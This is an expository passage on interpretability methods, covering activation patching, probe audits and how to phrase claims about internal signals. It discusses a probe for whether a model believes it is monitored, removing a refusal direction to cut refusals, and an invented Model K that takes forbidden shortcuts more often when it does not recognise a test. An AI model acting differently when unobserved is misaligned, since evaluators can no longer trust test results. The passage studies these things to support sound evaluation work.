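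Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in the value from a run on 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs on 5. Yet the third entry, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. The swap used the difference between the inputs in the first entry to change the dormant second entry.

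Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In the task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction to carry the order of the names, then removed the part of it in the null space of the next step. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it has reversed.

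| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Without its null part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from the part that later layers cannot read, and swapping the whole activation did not reproduce it. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. (For the residual stream, the null part is what three important attention heads ignore.)

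In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such results as facts about distributed representations. They point out that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they count this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components can share a signal, so a component may matter even if swapping it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. That objection does not apply to the names task, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

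Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the null-space check can reject a good direction. In the copying network, the third entry is the faithful direction. Removing its null part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this shortened vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1, which brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because its remaining part points the same way. So the check cannot separate good from bad directions in this network, and Wu and colleagues are right that it is not enough by itself.

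The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, the learned direction changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. For an evaluator, swapping the whole MLP activation is the more informative control. Two subspaces in the MLP might carry the signal and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found equally effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

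Later work considered all interventions that produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In real models, they found that mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and learned swaps also produced unnatural activations.

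A shift away from natural activations is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway that natural inputs never use, producing the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Whether such a hidden pathway is a problem depends on the claim, and it isn't one for someone who only wants to control the output. Grant and colleagues reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model, without losing accuracy, by training the swap to stay close to natural activations. They present this as a first step.

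### Auditing a refusal direction and a monitoring probe

A 2026 audit used these tests to separate two probes that both decode well. The refusal direction distinguished harmful from harmless prompts containing the same trigger words with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for simple text statistics. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by two percentage points. Adding it raised the refusal rate to 98%, 34 to 50 percentage points above the random, orthogonal and wrong-layer controls, and larger additions had larger effects.

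Subtracting the direction was less convincing, because it moved refusal by 18 points and an orthogonal control moved it by 17. The auditor therefore concluded that the model needs the direction, but did not give the strongest verdict on whether pushing along it is enough to control refusal. The removal result also deserves some caution, since removing a random direction usually changes the activation much less than removing this one.

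The second probe was meant to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. Its AUROC was 1.00, but fell to 0.50 when the auditor deleted one tag from the prompt. Deleting a random passage of the same length made little difference. Removing the probe's direction from the activations did not remove the associated behaviour. The auditor concluded that the probe detected the prompt's text rather than the model's belief.

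The tag test alone cannot establish that, because the tag was the model's only indication of whether it was being monitored, and without it even a perfect probe would have nothing to detect. The failed removal is more relevant, though the model could have used another route. A better test would include one prompt that conveys the same fact without the tag and another that keeps the tag but explains that it has nothing to do with monitoring. A probe that reads the tag would miss the first case and raise a false alarm in the second.

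## Deciding what to call the signal and reporting it

The refusal direction and the monitoring probe in that audit both had AUROCs above 0.95, but only intervening on the refusal direction had much effect. A paper that said the model "represents" both refusal and being monitored would hide this difference. Four descriptions cover most of the results the tests can produce.

### Four verdicts and their conditions

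| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Model-native over a stated domain | The signal beats the floor. Its scores agree across decoders, wordings and seeds, and it works on every kind of prompt in the domain. Changing it changes the model's behaviour more than control changes of equal size do. |
| Repeatable only as a subspace | The signal beats the floor, but retraining or rewording gives a different direction. The directions share a small space, with more overlap than chance would give, and a decoder restricted to that space still works. |
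| Observer-conditioned measurement | The signal beats the floor and repeats on new prompts with one observer, but a reasonable change of decoder, labels, wording or pooling gives different readings. |
| No signal above the floor | The decoder does no better than the best predictor without access to the trained model, on data that leave room to do better. |

The last condition matters because, on some data, probes score near the maximum even on untrained networks. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks that learn to solve equations from physics, and compared each trained network with "null" networks that were either untrained or trained on other equations. For the heat equation, probes recovered the solution's slope and curvature almost perfectly from every network, including the untrained ones. The trained network had learned the solution, with an error of only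 0.1%, but the target was so smooth that any network of that shape could represent it. In such a case, the report should say that the data cannot test the claim.

A finding of "no signal" also applies only to the decoders the researcher tried. *Case Study*, a review of linear probes on the Mechanistic Validity website, treats a probe's failure as evidence against representation but notes that linear probes can miss information stored nonlinearly.

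The table omits one common result, where a signal passes every stability test but an intervention has no effect or nobody has tried one. The paper can call such a signal decodable and stable across the observers tested, and say that it is unknown whether the model uses it. *Case Study* compares this to a drug that binds to a receptor but has no known effect on the patient. It grades claims based on probing alone as "proposed", and reserves "mechanistically supported" for claims that also have control tasks, an intervention and agreement between methods.

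### Fixing the pass marks first

Words like "agree" and "beats" need numbers, and those numbers are conventions. No theorem makes a correlation of 0.80 sufficient and 0.79 insufficient.

The choice of convention alone can decide a result. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained 12 toy networks to represent 400 features in 30 dimensions. A standard measure gives each feature a share of a dimension, and the shares should add up to about 30. In every network, the sum was within 0.3% of 30. Ignoring features with very short vectors lowered the sum for the same networks by as much as 24.8%, and two of them failed a test that allowed a shortfall of 15%.

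Researchers should therefore choose their pass marks before they see the results. For example, after developing their method on one group of equations, Patil and colleagues wrote five predictions into their scoring code. For probes, a result counted only if its R² was at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile of 23 null networks, and a prediction held if two thirds of its items passed. Before training networks on three new equations, they stored a timestamped hash of the code, a short string that changes if anyone edits the code.

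All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 items passing. For one of the new equations, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.99, against 0.15 for the null networks. One prediction, a negative control, was that a probe for the size of the solution, which almost any network represents, would not outperform the null networks by the required margin.

The researchers later ran a check they had not registered, and it weakened part of this result. They used a simple formula to predict the same terms from position, time and the network's own output. For the advection terms, the formula reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.96, so much of the probes' success there could come from the output. For the diffusion terms, it reached only 0.36 to 0.70, while the probes reached 0.99. Registering the predictions stopped the researchers from moving the pass mark, but it could not make up for a baseline they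 had not thought to include.

Patil and colleagues also report predictions they made in advance that failed on other equations. For example, they expected that removing a feature aligned with a physical concept would damage the solution more than removing a comparable feature, but for one equation it did less damage.

The failures mean different things, and a combined score would hide this, since a signal that passes five of six tests would score 0.83 whichever test it failed. If it failed the floor test, the wording of the prompts may explain the whole reading, but if it failed the intervention test, the model may contain the information without using it. A strong result on one test also can't make up for a failure on another. For example, a probe that detects answer options will still detect them after 59 successful retrainings.

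### An invented case, from table to sentence

Suppose evaluators want to know whether Model K has an internal signal for "this is a test". The model and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluators build a set of prompts that crosses context, format, topic and task, and add some long conversations. Ten people independently write contrast prompts. The main decoder is a difference of means at layer 24, averaged over tokens. The evaluators compare it with a logistic regression and with a score built from SAE features, and retrain the SAE with ten seeds. Careful readers asked to identify the tests reach an AUROC of 0.95, so it is possible to score above the floor on these data.

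| Test | Pass mark, fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | AUROC at least 0.05 above the best text-only classifier | 0.89 against 0.71 |
| Decoders | Scores of any two decoders correlate at 0.80 or more, within tests and within ordinary prompts | Lowest: 0.84 |
| Wordings | The same for any two of the ten contrast sets | Lowest: 0.82 |
| Seeds | The same for any two of the ten SAE seeds | Lowest: 0.86 |
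| Domains | AUROC of at least 0.80 on each held-out kind of prompt, without refitting | Lowest: 0.81 on short prompts, 0.58 in conversations of over 20 turns |
| Intervention | Effect at least 10 percentage points larger than that of a random change of equal size | 14 points against 1 |

For the intervention, the evaluators use short software tasks with a forbidden shortcut. Model K takes the shortcut in 35% of runs framed as ordinary use and 12% of runs framed as tests. When the evaluators swap scores from ordinary prompts into the test runs, the rate in those runs rises from 12% to 26%. A random change of equal size raises it from 12% to 13%.

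The evaluators also decided in advance that if one kind of prompt failed, they would exclude it from the claim and say so. Long conversations fail, so the verdict is "model-native over a stated domain", and the domain is short prompts. The paper could print this sentence:

> In Model K, a linear signal at layer 24 separates tests from ordinary use in short prompts about medicine and software, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.71 using the text alone. The scores are consistent across ten wordings, three decoders and ten SAE seeds. Changing the signal alters how often the model takes forbidden shortcuts in software tasks. The signal fails in conversations of over 20 turns.

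The sentence uses "a linear signal" because other signals might work equally well. It leaves out the word "aware" because the evaluators measured only one effect on one behaviour.

Now change only the row for wordings, so that the lowest correlation is 0.35. The paper can no longer describe the signal without naming the prompts behind it:

> A difference of means computed with contrast set 4 (printed in the appendix) at layer 24 of Model K, averaged over tokens, separates tests from ordinary use in short prompts with an AUROC of 0.89. Scores from the other nine sets correlate with the scores from set 4 at 0.35 to 0.78.

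This is an observer-conditioned measurement. The intervention still shows that the direction from set 4 can affect the model's shortcuts, but a reading from another set may measure something else. The evaluators also can't use set 4 alone to say that Model K recognises tests better than another model does.

Before reaching this verdict, the evaluators should check whether the ten directions share a small subspace. They could fit a three-dimensional subspace to the directions from five of the contrast sets and measure how much of the other five directions' squared length lies in it. In a model with 4,096 activation entries, less than 0.1% of a random direction's squared length would lie there on average. If the figure for the other five is 90%, and a decoder restricted to the subspace still works on new prompts, the signal is repeatable as a subspace. The sentence should then name the subspace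 and its dimension, and make no claim about any one direction inside it.

Changing the floor has the largest effect. If the best text-only classifier scored 0.88, the direction's advantage would be 0.01, and the paper should report no signal above the floor. The good results in the stability rows would then show only that many decoders can detect the same words.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova varied format and context separately. The extra row of results changed the supportable claim about the standard probe from "this probe detects evaluations" to "this probe detects benchmark format". A row for prompts from new sources could also change the claim that the paired probe learned the underlying concept.

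### A reporting template

Noël points out that the wording of the contrast prompts never appears in the reported number. A reader who sees "AUROC 0.89" cannot tell which observer produced it. A short report can fix this by filling in these lines:

- Claim: the quantity measured, and whether it should repeat as a score, a direction or a subspace.
- Observer: model version, layer, tokens and pooling, decoder, training data, labelling rule, full contrast prompts and, for an SAE, its width, number of active features and seeds.
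- Pass marks: the number for each test, and when the researcher fixed it.
- Floor and ceiling: the best text-only score, the score of a direction with no relevant content, and an estimate of what the full input allows.
- Changes of observer: every decoder, wording, labelling rule and seed tried, with the result of each.
- Domain: the kinds of prompt on which the decoder worked without refitting, and those on which it failed.
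- Intervention: the change made, its size, the controls, and the behaviour measured.
- Alternatives: the explanations that the tests did not rule out.
- Verdict: one sentence that names the domain or the observer.

Several of these lines follow Joshi and colleagues' checklist for interpretability claims. For comparisons between models, Noël also recommends using many prompts, pairing every evaluation framing with every ordinary one, and reporting each prompt's score separately.

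Published papers often fill in part of the template. Heidari and colleagues report that they matched their 16 pairs of contrast prompts in style, length and topic, and kept them separate from the four datasets used for testing. They argue that this matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. A second, independently written set of pairs would test that argument.

The verb in the final sentence needs as much care as the numbers. Joshi and colleagues match "predicts" and "is decodable from" to probing, and "influences" and "mediates" to interventions. They treat "encodes" as a strong statement about mechanism in the guide they used to rate claims, but list "X encodes Y" as a claim of association in their checklist for authors. Even specialists don't use the word consistently, so it's safer to name the test, as in "a linear probe predicts the label from layer 24".

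### Can a theorem certify the result?

Retraining decoders takes a lot of compute, so a proof that a feature must survive a given change would be valuable. Tajfar and Tajfar propose such certificates, using synthetic data whose true features are known. A dictionary "recovers" a feature if the best-matching SAE direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least t with it.

Let v be the true feature, a the best match in the first dictionary, and a′ the direction closest to a in the second, all with length 1 and with the sign of a′ chosen to bring it as close to a as possible. Moving from a to a′ can lower the match by at most the distance between them:

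|a·v| − |a′·v| ≤ ‖a − a′‖

If a's match exceeds t by at least the distance between a and a′, the second dictionary must recover the feature too. For example, if t is 0.927 and the match is 0.970, the certificate applies only if a′ lies within 0.043 of a, an angle of about 2.5 degrees.

Tajfar and Tajfar tested the certificates on 384 features in 100 dimensions, with dictionaries of 1,024 directions. The certificates were never wrong under small artificial changes to a dictionary, but they did not guarantee the recovery of any feature when SAEs were retrained with new seeds. Even between two points in the same training run, directions near a typical feature moved by about 21 degrees, while the typical feature was only 3 to 5 degrees from the pass mark.

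The same experiment shows that a threshold can exaggerate instability and an average can hide it. At a threshold of 0.927, 55% of the features were recovered with at least one of three seeds but not with all three. Yet the average match was about 0.90 for every seed and differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds. Many features probably lay close to the threshold, where a small change in the match determines whether a feature counts as recovered. But for one pair of seeds, the number of recovered features changed by only 12 while 134 individual features changed status. An evaluator who cares about one feature would therefore learn little from the stable average.

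Applying a certificate also requires information that an evaluator rarely has. A researcher must know the true feature and already have the second dictionary, and could then check directly whether the dictionary recovers the feature. The method would save work only if a theorem limited how far retraining can move the directions, which Tajfar and Tajfar leave as an open problem. Such a theorem would still cover only stability, so a certified feature could respond to answer options or go unused by the model.

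### Does agreement show that a signal is real?

The verdict "model-native" relies on an older idea about science. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that make different simplifications, and trusting the results they share. The philosopher William Wimsatt extended this to measurement in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He took being detectable in several independent ways as a sign that something is real and not a product of one instrument.

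The usual objection is that the observers may share an error. Suppose a signal is equally likely to be real or an artefact, and each of three decoders detects real signals 90% of the time and artefacts 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, three detections multiply the odds that the signal is real by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, raising the probability from 50% to 96%. If all three decoders depend on the same flawed labels and always succeed or fail together, three detections only triple the odds, and the probability rises to 75%.

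Wimsatt recognised this danger and discussed a set of biological models that agreed largely because they shared assumptions. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the method, but it does mean that researchers should choose observers by naming an error the current ones could share and adding an observer that could not make it. Patil and colleagues did this when they computed the physical quantities from independent solutions of the equations. If they had used the network's own output, the quantities would have correlated with its last layer whether or not the network had learned any physics.

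Others doubt that a model contains an observer-free concept. Joshi and colleagues borrow the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment allows a particular agent to do. In their account, what a researcher can discover in a model depends on the available interactions, such as probing, steering or changing the prompt. Asking which member of an equivalence class is the true concept is like asking whether a circle's true description uses Cartesian or polar coordinates.

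On this view, every verdict is relative to a list of interactions, but some verdicts are still more informative than others. If a signal persists across ten wordings, three decoders and an intervention, we can rule out many explanations that we couldn't rule out by testing it with one wording. Joshi and colleagues accept this, since they regard the structure that stays invariant as what research can identify.

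Both sides would run the same tests but describe a later failure differently. If a new kind of prompt separates testing from exam format, a realist would say that the old label was wrong, while someone who holds the affordance view would say that the new interaction revealed a distinction the old ones could not. Either way, the sentence in the paper has to change, so the evaluator can use the four verdicts without settling the dispute.

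Choosing the interactions remains difficult. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to define interpretability by symmetries, which are changes that should preserve an explanation's meaning. If two internal descriptions produce the same behaviour but different explanations, the difference comes from the interpreter. Joshi and colleagues worry that researchers will favour symmetries that suit human concepts and overlook other structure that affects the model's behaviour. The same could happen with a list of "reasonable" changes of observer. A signal might fail because the researcher grouped prompts that the model treats as different.

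### When a useful monitor is enough

Pragmatists would say much of this is unnecessary for a tool that works. Joshi and colleagues connect this position to Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that scientists can accept a theory because it predicts what they observe, without believing its claims about what they cannot observe. Similarly, an engineer can use SAE features for prediction and control without claiming they are the model's own concepts.

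A company that wants a monitor for one known kind of dangerous request usually needs only low rates of missed cases and false alarms on the requests it will receive, at the threshold it will use. The signal may be observer-conditioned, because the company can keep the observer fixed. The company can skip the intervention, and it doesn't need agreement between seeds if it keeps the same decoder. The floor is still worth measuring, because a text classifier that works equally well would be cheaper and easier to inspect.

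Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes for monitoring Google's Gemini as an example of careful wording. The paper reports how well the probes work and where they fail to generalise, and makes no claim about what the model encodes.

Even a monitor needs the domain test, because the requests may change. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes built on SAE features fail when the kind of data changes. An update to the model can also move the signal. A company that relies on a monitor without knowing why it works has to retest it after each such change, and may learn of a failure only after the monitor has missed something.

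To rank two models by how readily they recognise tests, an evaluator needs scores that mean the same thing in both models and a ranking that holds when the wording changes. One monitor could catch 90% of tests in model A and another could catch 90% in model B, but if each uses its own direction and threshold, these rates don't show which model recognises tests more readily.

A claim about the model's inner state needs an intervention as well. To say that a model resisted a forbidden shortcut because it recognised the test, an evaluator needs a result like the one in Model K's intervention row. Even that result supports only a claim about how often Model K takes shortcuts across many runs, not an explanation of any single run.
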